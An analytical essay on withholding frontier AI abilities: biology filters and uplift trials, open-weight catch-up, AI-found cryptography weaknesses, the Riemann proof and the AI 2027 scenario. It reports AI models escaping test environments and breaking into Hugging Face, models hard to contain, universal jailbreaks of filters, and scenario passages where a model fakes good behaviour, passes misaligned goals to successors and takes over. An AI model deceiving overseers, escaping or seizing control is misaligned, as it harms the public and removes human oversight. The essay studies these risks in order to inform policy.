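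Researchers disliked the block, and a precise one is hard to build because the knowledge behind medicines and poisons overlaps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying the toxic parts of snake venom. In August the company retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. After that, Fable 5 could explain a blood test, but it still wouldn't help with professional virology or drug development.

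Anthropic still sells one model in two forms, but vetted life scientists can now apply for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, as security teams can. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a test of scientific research tasks of 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the less restricted one. The filter therefore makes very little difference to most scientists, though a virologist may lose nearly everything the new model offers.

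Anthropic says that without the broad filter it would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a good argument for blocking one ability instead of a whole model. Designers and programmers could start adjusting in June, without waiting for Anthropic to work out which biology questions were safe.

### What the trials measured

Developers have used several kinds of evidence to decide that filters were necessary, the simplest being written tests. One test asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below experts on this test to scoring well above them.

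A model's high score doesn't show that it would help a criminal, so Anthropic also ran trials with people. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and people who used Claude Opus 4 got much higher scores and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 with earlier models found no significant difference.

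Having a written plan for a biological weapon is still far from being able to make one. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic, harmless laboratory tasks and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so hands-on laboratory skills may be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed. Eight people are too few to settle that, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study in 2025. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real danger, because such weapons are difficult to produce in practice.

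Public access would provide evidence that these trials can't. Volunteers stop after two days, but a determined group might continue for a year. Trials are also bad at detecting rare successes. If one novice in a thousand could do something dangerous with a model's help, a trial of eight people would miss this more than 99% of the time, and a trial of 150 about 86% of the time. A million users would include about a thousand such people, though very few of them would want to hurt anyone.

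Patel's comparison with airplanes works because engineers can study a crash and ground the other planes. With biological weapons, the evidence that a novice could make one might be an outbreak. Researchers could also learn from failed attempts, but people who fail to make a weapon don't usually report it.

A filtered model can provide some of this evidence more safely. The developer sees what people ask for and how they try to get around the filter, without giving them the answer. OpenAI learned about spam and other misuse from its early customers in a similar way. Filtered requests don't show what would have happened if people had received the answer, so finding that out still requires laboratory studies.

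### Defenses that take years

The case for blocking an ability is stronger in biology than in hacking, mainly because defenders are much slower. Mozilla can repair a flaw and send the fix to Firefox users within days or weeks, and the AI that found the flaw can help write the fix. In biology, a good idea still has to become a physical product. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinics among the things useful progress depends on.

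COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever made. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December. By then, the world had recorded about 1.5 million deaths. Developers had a head start from years of work on related viruses. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments can build other defenses before a new disease appears, but they have been slow to do so. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. The US government published guidance on this in 2010, and OpenAI's plan from June 2026 still lists better screening as work to be done. Hospitals need equipment and staff to detect an unusual infection early. Masks are simple to store, yet many countries ran short of them in the spring of 2020.

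The first serious misuse could also do far more harm than one in hacking. Criminals can shut down a hospital's computers for weeks, but the hospital usually recovers. A virus that spreads between people can cause harm far from its original target. Anthropic describes this as a low-probability, high-impact scenario, which seems right given how little evidence there is of novices succeeding in a laboratory.

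Physical work slows attackers down as well. They need equipment and materials, and governments can control some of these whichever AI model an attacker has used. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that export controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict ingredients rather than information. Biology is harder to police. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, in a collection of essays on AI and terrorism, points out that biological laboratories don't have the large, distinctive buildings that help inspectors find nuclear programs.

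Anderljung and Hazell would restrict an AI ability when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and developers can target the restriction well. Biology clearly meets the first condition, and it probably meets the second until the slow defenses exist. Fable 5 failed the third at launch because its filter caught students and patients along with everyone else, but the August version came much closer to meeting it. Software is less likely to meet the second condition because, with enough effort, defenders could eventually remove most of the flaws.

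### GLM-5.2 and the time that is left

A filter only protects against people who have to use the filtered model. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system. In the toy model's terms, the public level of dangerous biology knowledge depends on the most capable model that will share it.

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI tested the model and found that it refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks.

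"None" applies only to SaferAI's set of tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused some sensitive biology questions. It answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The difference between SaferAI's and CAISI's results matters little for a determined attacker, who can remove an open model's refusals.

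Nobody has published a good estimate of how far open models lag in dangerous biology, so the table below uses AISI's figures for hacking, which are 4 to 7 months for recent open models and up to 10 months for earlier ones.

| What the developer had concluded | First public model | Free equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic couldn't rule out help for novices | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
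| OpenAI rated the risk "High" as a precaution | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic found that "significant uplift" was possible | Fable 5, June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The time to prepare for the abilities that worried developers in 2025 has probably run out. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after ChatGPT Agent. No known attack has followed, which fits the view that laboratory work is still a serious obstacle, or that the 2025 precautions came early.

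The buffer for the abilities that made Anthropic block almost all biology in Fable 5 may already be over, and it probably won't last beyond April 2027. Open models lag by about three months in general ability, which suggests an end date early in that range, but they may be slower to catch up in biology, as they have been in hacking.

A vaccine factory takes far longer than a few months to build, but the warning came well before Fable 5. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected its next models to reach the "High" level, so governments have had about a year and a half to start on screening and stockpiles. Toner's adaptation buffer begins with such a forecast, and here the forecast gave defenders more time than the filters did.

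### Whether an overhang still builds

A hidden gap does grow between what closed models can do in biology and what the public can use, because each new version can do more and the public gets only part of it. On a test of protein design, a skill with many medical uses, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for the weaker Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because the scores are so close, developers have to filter more than their best model.

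But gradually releasing this ability to the public would do little to close the absorption gap. A health ministry needs money and a credible warning to stock masks, and it can get both while the ability stays blocked.

Scientists who work on defenses are the important exception, because they need to use the models. OpenAI announced a program for trusted biodefense developers in May. In June Anthropic promised biomedical researchers access within weeks, but its *Expanding support for scientists* shows that by August it had enrolled only its first participants, and most biologists were still limited to weaker models. Delays like this make a later shock worse, because an attacker can use an open model without applying for access.

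A filter can also fail suddenly. The model already runs on servers that millions of people can reach, so a universal jailbreak would make the ability available to anyone who learned the method. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of such jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. After a filter fails, the developer can repair it or switch the model off, which Z.ai can't do with its openly released GLM-5.2. A public model with a faulty filter is therefore less dangerous than an open release, but more dangerous than a model kept inside the company.

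### The case for an early disaster

One participant in an online discussion in 2026 went much further and preferred a dangerous model in public to the same model working in secret on its maker's research. The discussion followed a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. The participant argued that disasters are inevitable because models keep improving and nobody is likely to solve alignment soon. Early disasters, in this view, would be milder because weaker models would cause them, and one or two might alarm the public enough to act.

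The participant also called it immoral to argue for weaker controls or rushed releases, and admitted that the argument depends on public alarm leading to better outcomes. The participant's main concern was AI that pursues its own goals, but the reasoning also matters for biology, because anyone who accepts it could ask why companies should filter these answers at all.

The claim about size is the weakest part. A weaker model may do less damage if it goes wrong while managing a company's computers. But the number of deaths from a disease depends mostly on how it spreads and how quickly people respond. A weaker model makes a novice less likely to succeed, but if the novice does succeed, the outbreak won't necessarily be smaller.

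Even a smaller disaster has to prevent a lot of later harm to be worth having. If it is a tenth as bad as the one it might prevent, the response to it has to cut the chance of the later disaster by more than ten percentage points. If it is half as bad, the cut has to exceed 50 points, which is impossible unless the later disaster was more likely than not.

The historical evidence on how governments respond to biological disasters is mixed. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Within three years the US had committed $5.6 billion to buying vaccines and drugs against such attacks, although the attacks of September 11 had also frightened legislators. This is the best example for the early-disaster argument, but the attack could stay small because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. COVID-19 shows that a much larger disaster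 doesn't guarantee a better response. It killed millions, but countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. That August the US government began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, even though some of the fastest COVID vaccines had used that technology.

People would also have to know that AI had contributed. The developer of an open model has no record of how people use it, and investigators might take years to establish where an outbreak came from. A disaster without a clear cause could start a dispute over blame and leave AI policy mostly unchanged.

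OpenAI rejected this approach in 2025, writing that it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The early-disaster argument becomes an excuse when a company uses it to justify a release, because no outcome could then count against the decision. If nothing went wrong, the company could say the model was safe, and if many people died, it could say the public needed the warning. The company would collect the revenue either way, and the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

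The participant's request for more openness about what happens inside AI companies is much easier to defend. Developers can publish their trial results, report serious attempts at misuse and show legislators what an unfiltered model can do. The neglect of the 2026 security advice suggests that such warnings may persuade fewer people than a disaster would, but a government that ignores one warning can still act on a later one.

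## The Riemann proof and the cryptography warning: abilities announced without release

Developers can announce an ability without giving people access to it, as they have done with biology. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These two cases help show how far people can adjust to an ability they have only heard about.

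### A proof that anyone can check

Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a statement and millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, and he hadn't yet written an ordinary paper.

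A mathematician can run the checker on the Lean code without using Claude, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result. Experts still have to make sure that the theorem in the code means what it should, as the cryptographer Matthew Green had explained about such proofs in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), but that is far less work than reading 250,000 pages.

The public learned much less about the model. Mills describes it only as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from Alpöge's guidance or a large computing budget. Outsiders also can't tell from one success how many other problems the model failed to solve.

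Anthropic doesn't seem to have timed the announcement to prepare anyone. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

Mathematicians had some warning from earlier results. In September, OpenAI had announced that an advanced model had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, and a dispute over credit followed. Harrison Dupré describes mathematicians' reaction to AI's growing role as a mix of excitement, curiosity and sadness. Alpöge wrote that he had lost "a principal guiding light", but he also thought he had seen the start of something far greater across science.

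Mathematicians can act on the news without having the model. A doctoral student can choose a different thesis topic, and a university can reconsider what it rewards. But they can't test the model on their own problems or practice working with it. Sutskever's view that people need to see powerful AI applies only partly here, because mathematicians saw what the model produced but not how it worked. People outside mathematics saw even less, since a proof about prime numbers gives an accountant little idea of what the same model could do with a tax return.

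On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies said that models able to solve unsolved mathematical problems had "real implications" for digital security. Cryptography depends on hard mathematical problems, and AI companies had already told the government about weaknesses in some of them. The Riemann proof doesn't break any code by itself, since codebreakers could always assume that the hypothesis was true and test their methods.

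### What the companies disclosed about cryptography, and what they kept back

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank must agree on a secret key over a connection that strangers can read. The browser also checks a digital signature to confirm it has reached the real bank. Websites have long used RSA or elliptic curve cryptography for both tasks. These methods rely on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

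A large enough quantum computer could do it. None exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already published "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. In their joint statement that day, the agencies said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

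Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, and said his agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

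On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and both companies had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret. They will move their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner, instead of "several years out". They are also adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

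Anthropic had been much more open about two earlier sets of findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented the first, which came from work with Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | What the weakness affects | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher | A detailed account |
| November 30 | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards | Research papers, after outside cryptographers and the US government had seen the results |
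| December 2 and 5 | Unnamed algorithms now in use | A warning without technical details |

The July findings affected no system in use, and the November findings gave nobody a practical attack, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk. It said less when an attacker might have been able to use the information.

The two latest announcements were easy to confuse. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic said its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the new cryptographic standards had fallen somewhat. On Wednesday, the NSA told people to adopt those standards quickly. On Saturday, after people had spent three days guessing, the companies clarified that the weaknesses in current cryptography were unrelated to Monday's papers and that the new standards don't share them.

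### Why a change of standards takes years

If a cryptographic algorithm has a mathematical weakness, everyone who uses it has to replace it. Mozilla can't fix the weakness by correcting Firefox's code, because a program can follow the algorithm perfectly and still be insecure.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA asked operators to inventory the algorithms they use, including those inside products they bought from other companies. It also asked them to modernize the system of certificates and keys that lets computers verify each other's identity, update the software that sets up secure connections, and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. Both ends of a connection need the new algorithm, so a hospital that finishes early may still have to wait for its suppliers.

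Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A few browser makers and cloud companies can switch a very large number of connections at once. But that doesn't help old industrial equipment and specialized systems, whose owners often have the least money and staff.

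Governments had expected the change to take years. Britain wants organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and the NCSC kept that timetable after the warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, but sets deadlines for their most important systems of 2030 for agreeing keys and 2031 for signatures. Otto instead reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030.

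### Whether the warning was itself a shock

Bitcoin investors reacted first. Bitcoin uses elliptic curve signatures to prove who owns which coins, so someone who could forge those signatures could spend other people's coins. On December 3 the price fell about 13% and touched $50,926, its lowest since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of that day's selling to the NSA's call. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by December 5 the price was below $41,000, about half its November 4 level.

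The warning doesn't explain all of that. If $41,000 was about half the November 4 price, Bitcoin was worth roughly $82,000 that day. A 13% fall to about $51,000 means it was worth a little under $60,000 just before the December 3 selling. More than half of the month's loss therefore came before that selling.

Some of the later loss may also have been reasonable. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast for Bitcoin to $100,000 because Bitcoin has no central authority that can order an upgrade. If the discoveries do affect Bitcoin's signatures, the price would have fallen whenever investors found out. A quieter announcement could have spread the fall over more days without preventing it.

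The warning's vagueness probably added to the alarm. Tsai (2026) collected some of the experts' guesses in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, concluded from the NSA's guidance that someone had probably broken or greatly weakened the most common elliptic curves, while RSA might be safe for now. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed on the matter, called it "a big deal" and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. But Matishak and Martin point out that in its guidance the NSA suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, and doesn't say that anyone has broken the algorithms it tells operators to remove.

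*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports two more opinions. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one widely used elliptic curve was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" for weaknesses that may not yet be practical to exploit. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. A security manager who read all of this would have had trouble deciding what to replace first.

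Soghoian worries that organizations will now rush a change they should plan and test. A rushed upgrade costs more and can take important systems offline, even if no attacker uses the weakness. In the toy model, preparation during a hold only helps, but real preparation can also do harm when a warning is urgent and nobody knows exactly what it covers.

Still, this shock was small compared with what a working public attack could cause. Investors lost money and security staff had a difficult week, but the staff could start replacing old algorithms before criminals had a way to break them.

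### What a release would have changed

Releasing the models with this ability unblocked would almost certainly have made things worse. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a skilled outside team with the same models could probably have found them too. Defenders couldn't have used the models to repair the algorithms and would still have needed years to replace them.

Secrecy can also protect messages sent in the past, which preparation can't. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New cryptography will protect future messages, but nobody can add it to a copy that a foreign intelligence service stored last year. If the weaknesses allow someone to read those copies, only keeping the method secret can protect them.

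Green had argued for openness in July, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new algorithms. If AI finds a flaw in a proposed algorithm, its designers can fix or abandon it before anyone depends on it. This is a strong argument for using AI to test HAWK in public, but a much weaker one for testing an algorithm that billions of devices already use.

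Telling people more about the weaknesses, without releasing the models or methods, might have made the warning less of a shock. The government could have named the affected algorithms, so that owners of systems using other algorithms knew they had more time. This would also have shown attackers where to look, but the NSA had already listed algorithms to remove and Prince had named the two main families, so attackers could already make a fair guess. Keeping the names secret may have delayed attackers only slightly and left defenders confused.

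Outside experts could also have helped by telling the public how serious the secret findings were. Anthropic showed its November papers to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers, before publishing them, but in December no comparable group gave the public such an assessment. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know have had to promise secrecy. Whitehouse's confirmation added a second government's word, but no details people could use.

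Telling governments first is also risky. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into those of other countries, so it has a reason to keep a weakness secret while it uses it. There is no evidence that it did so here, and it did tell people to replace the old algorithms. But the companies won't say when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned everyone else.

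Toner's adaptation buffer began for most people on December 2, and they don't know how long it will last. Freely downloadable models have recently taken three to seven months to match released models in general ability and hacking. If one matched this ability as quickly, it would arrive between March and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch and more than three years before Britain's deadline. The wait could be longer, because the unreleased models may be further ahead than released ones usually are, or shorter, because they had the ability before December.

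Anthropic and OpenAI expect others to catch up. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Critics of withholding also start from the premise that the ability will spread anyway, but the two companies used it to argue for continued research and a faster switch, without releasing the models.

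### Employees who doubt that the models can be released

On November 24, four days after the Riemann announcement, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They also said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

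According to these sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought researchers could still solve the safety problems. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report, and they cover two rival companies. But both companies have thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many employees" could mean most of the safety researchers or a small part of the workforce. The Riemann proof is public evidence that an internal model was very strong, but it doesn't measure the gap between internal and released models or show that anyone lost control of the model.

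OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

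Anthropic's sentence is truer of some dangers than of others. Keeping a model internal makes it a good deal safer from misuse by criminals, because far fewer people can ask it for help. It may help very little if the model deceives its developers or tries to escape their control, because staff still give it access to private code and powerful computers. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a model can harm someone outside the company without being released.

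Employees who think a model is too hard to control for public release therefore need a separate reason to think the company can use it safely. Mills describes one proposed compromise, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. People would get more results like the Riemann proof but would have to rely on the companies to tell them what else the models could do.

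### What people learn from each kind of disclosure

A company can disclose an ability in several ways without selling the model to everyone. In September, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but give the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

| Form of disclosure | Example | Who learns | What they learn | What they still don't know |
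|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The cryptography warning | Anyone who hears it, with details only for those in private briefings | That they should prepare | How bad the danger is, and often what it affects |
| Demonstration | The Riemann proof | Mostly people able to judge the result | What the model can do at its best | How often it fails, and whether it would help them |
| Limited release | Mythos Preview | The chosen users | What the model does with their own work | What people outside the group would discover |
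| Public release | ChatGPT | Anyone who tries it, including criminals and rivals | Its everyday uses and failures | What the developer has blocked or kept back |

An announcement can reach more people than a limited release, but they have to trust the company's claims. The December warning was harder to dismiss than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, because two rivals had made similar discoveries and two governments had backed them. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

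People need to trust a company less when they can check its demonstration themselves, as they can with the Lean code. But the company still chooses what to show. Anthropic and OpenAI can publish an impressive proof without mentioning the same model's failures or a more worrying skill, both of which users would find if the model were public.

An announcement works best when people already know what they have to do. NIST had published the post-quantum standards, and governments had written a plan for dealing with quantum computers. Security staff could follow that plan to replace old algorithms without having the codebreaking model, and the warning gave them a reason to stop delaying.

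Most people affected by AI have no such plan. Before ChatGPT arrived in 2022, nobody could have given schools a reliable list of changes to make, because teachers first had to see what students did with it. Mathematicians are in a similar position after the Riemann proof. They know that a model can solve a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, but they will need to use such models to find out which parts of their work still need a person.

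## Models used in secret to build their successors: the AI 2027 scenario

A company that keeps its strongest model from the public can still use it for AI research. The model then helps build a stronger one, which helps build the next, and outsiders may see none of them until much later. This is the plot of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and three other authors. Mythos Preview worried people mainly because of what it could do to other people's software. A model that does AI research raises a different concern because it can make the gap between a company's secret models and its public ones grow faster.

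### The story of OpenBrain

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company discovers better ways to train AI. OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it mainly wants to use it for research. Only a small group inside the company and some US officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

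In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which programs better than any person, and in July the public gets a smaller, cheaper version. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and makes about a year's progress every week. By then the public's newest model is two months old and already far out of date.

In October, a whistleblower reveals to The New York Times that Agent-4's goals differ from those its makers intended. The scenario then has two endings. In the milder one, OpenBrain slows down and replaces Agent-4 with models that people can monitor more easily. In the other, as Lifland recounts in *Beware delaying public deployment*, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, and by December company and government leaders defer to it. One of Agent-5's descendants kills off humanity in 2030.

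Lifland thinks secrecy contributed to this ending. Only the company and a few senior officials saw AI research speeding up, while everyone else judged AI by models that were months behind. AI 2027 could equally have described a public that knew everything and still did nothing, so the story is not evidence that openness would have helped. But it assumes that AI greatly speeds up AI research and that the public sees only old versions, and we can check both assumptions against real companies.

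### Why Lifland worries more about internal use

In mid-2026, Lifland set out his argument as a loop. A company uses a model for AI research, and the model helps make a more capable successor, which the company releases. If the successor wants to seize power from people and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research, and the loop repeats.

The disaster in this account follows a public release, but Lifland thinks testing each model just before release would come too late to prevent it. A model that does all of a company's research largely determines its successor's goals, so if its own goals are wrong, it can do the decisive damage before anyone considers a launch. Delaying only the launch leaves this danger in place and widens the hidden gap.

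He also doubts that a company could keep a dangerous successor inside for long. The model might fake good behavior in tests, outmaneuver the people deciding on its release, escape, or be stolen. Rivals' progress would also pressure the company to use such a valuable system. One reader replied that a model still inside the company was probably much more likely to take over than a released one, which is a further reason not to rely on a test before launch.

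The argument assumes that a research model can pass on its goals to its successor, and nobody has shown that it can do so reliably. A misaligned model might have as much trouble controlling its successor as people do. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need this assumption. Staff who rely on a model's code and experiments may miss its mistakes, and those mistakes can affect the successor whatever the model's goals are.

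Earlier release wouldn't remove this danger by itself, since a company could release a model and use it for research the same day. Release mainly helps with the sudden shock. Whether the successor is safe depends on what happens during the research.

### His objections to himself

Lifland expects that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would make people safer in the short run. He is less sure about the effect over one to five years, because a public release also helps more defenders and shows people the risks. In his best case for withholding, companies never release anything near their strongest model, and defenders always keep a large advantage. This would be expensive and require a lot of discipline, and if the public models later improved suddenly, people might be less prepared than if the improvement had been gradual. The staggered release in the toy model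 had the same weakness.

Lifland considers help for rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its outputs, so powerful AI arrives sooner and the leading company has less time to spare. He guesses that the benefits are larger, but doesn't estimate either.

He suggests that a company could reduce this problem by blocking the use of its public model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic began to do with Fable 5. But that would undermine part of his own case, because people who try a public model that is deliberately bad at AI research won't see the ability he most wants them to notice.

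Lifland also accepts that delaying public release might be a first step toward delaying internal use, and asks people who support it for that reason to admit this, at least to themselves. Otherwise, he is wary of policies that mostly burden public release, including parts of the EU's AI Act and proposals to make developers liable for substantial harm. He thinks these policies may do more harm than good, but says he is "far from confident".

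### Release before research, and Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Lifland says in a footnote that companies should release a model that can do nearly all AI research before they use it for their own research, which reverses the usual order. Patel's proposal of December 2 applies a similar order to every model and adds a 90-day wait. Lifland accepts that internal use might help a company check a model's alignment, but he would rather the model were first used for work where mistakes matter less. He adds that a model too dangerous to release or to use internally may also be too dangerous to train.

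The rule would be hard to enforce, because companies start using snapshots of a model before its training ends. An inspector would have to determine, from records that only the company has, whether a snapshot was being tested or was writing code for the next training run. The rule could also conflict with the biology filters, unless releasing a filtered model satisfied it.

Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that training an artificial general intelligence in secret would be unsafe, because too few people would be looking for signs of misalignment, and unethical, because a small group could gain enormous power. He wanted companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements and let employees talk about how they use the models. He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company still used internally.

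He had once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He came to believe that they would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out even if the American public didn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Critics replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union did, so disclosure would give rivals real help. It could point them to the right research, attract investors and supply outputs for distillation. A supporter of Kokotajlo's proposal answered that people in the industry already mostly know what is happening, while outsiders can dismiss it as hype unless they hear it from a credible source. The supporter thought the main question was whether a company with a longer lead would spend more on safety.

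If 10,000 people had access, unauthorized users would almost certainly get in too, since a few Discord users got into Mythos Preview when only about 50 organizations had it. But outside researchers would never hold the model's weights, and the company could monitor what each of them asked.

### What a fixed delay hides

The length of a hold is a poorer guide to the hidden gap when AI is improving faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length now doubles about every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

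If a company's internal models stay *t* months ahead of the public models, they can handle tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long, where *d* is the doubling time in months. The last column assumes that using the models for internal research halves the present doubling time.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
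| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 102 times |

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the present rate of progress, an internal model four months ahead would handle tasks of about 58 hours, and one a year ahead about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the older, slower rate, withholding a model for six months concealed less than a doubling in task length, but it would conceal a tenfold increase if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months.

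The table shows why a policy that was reasonable in 2023 may not be reasonable now. At today's rate, a seven-month hold like OpenAI's with GPT-4 would hide a nearly fourfold difference in task length. Ten times the task length doesn't mean ten times the harm, however, and the tasks are a poor guide to work that is hard to grade. In the toy model, doubling the pace of internal progress during a six-month hold produces a public jump of 12 units, the same as a year's hold at the old pace.

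As progress speeds up, an open-weight model that stays four months behind the best models falls further behind them in ability each year, so defenders with the best models have a larger advantage. But when it catches up with a withheld model, everyone who relied on public models also faces a larger jump in ability.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

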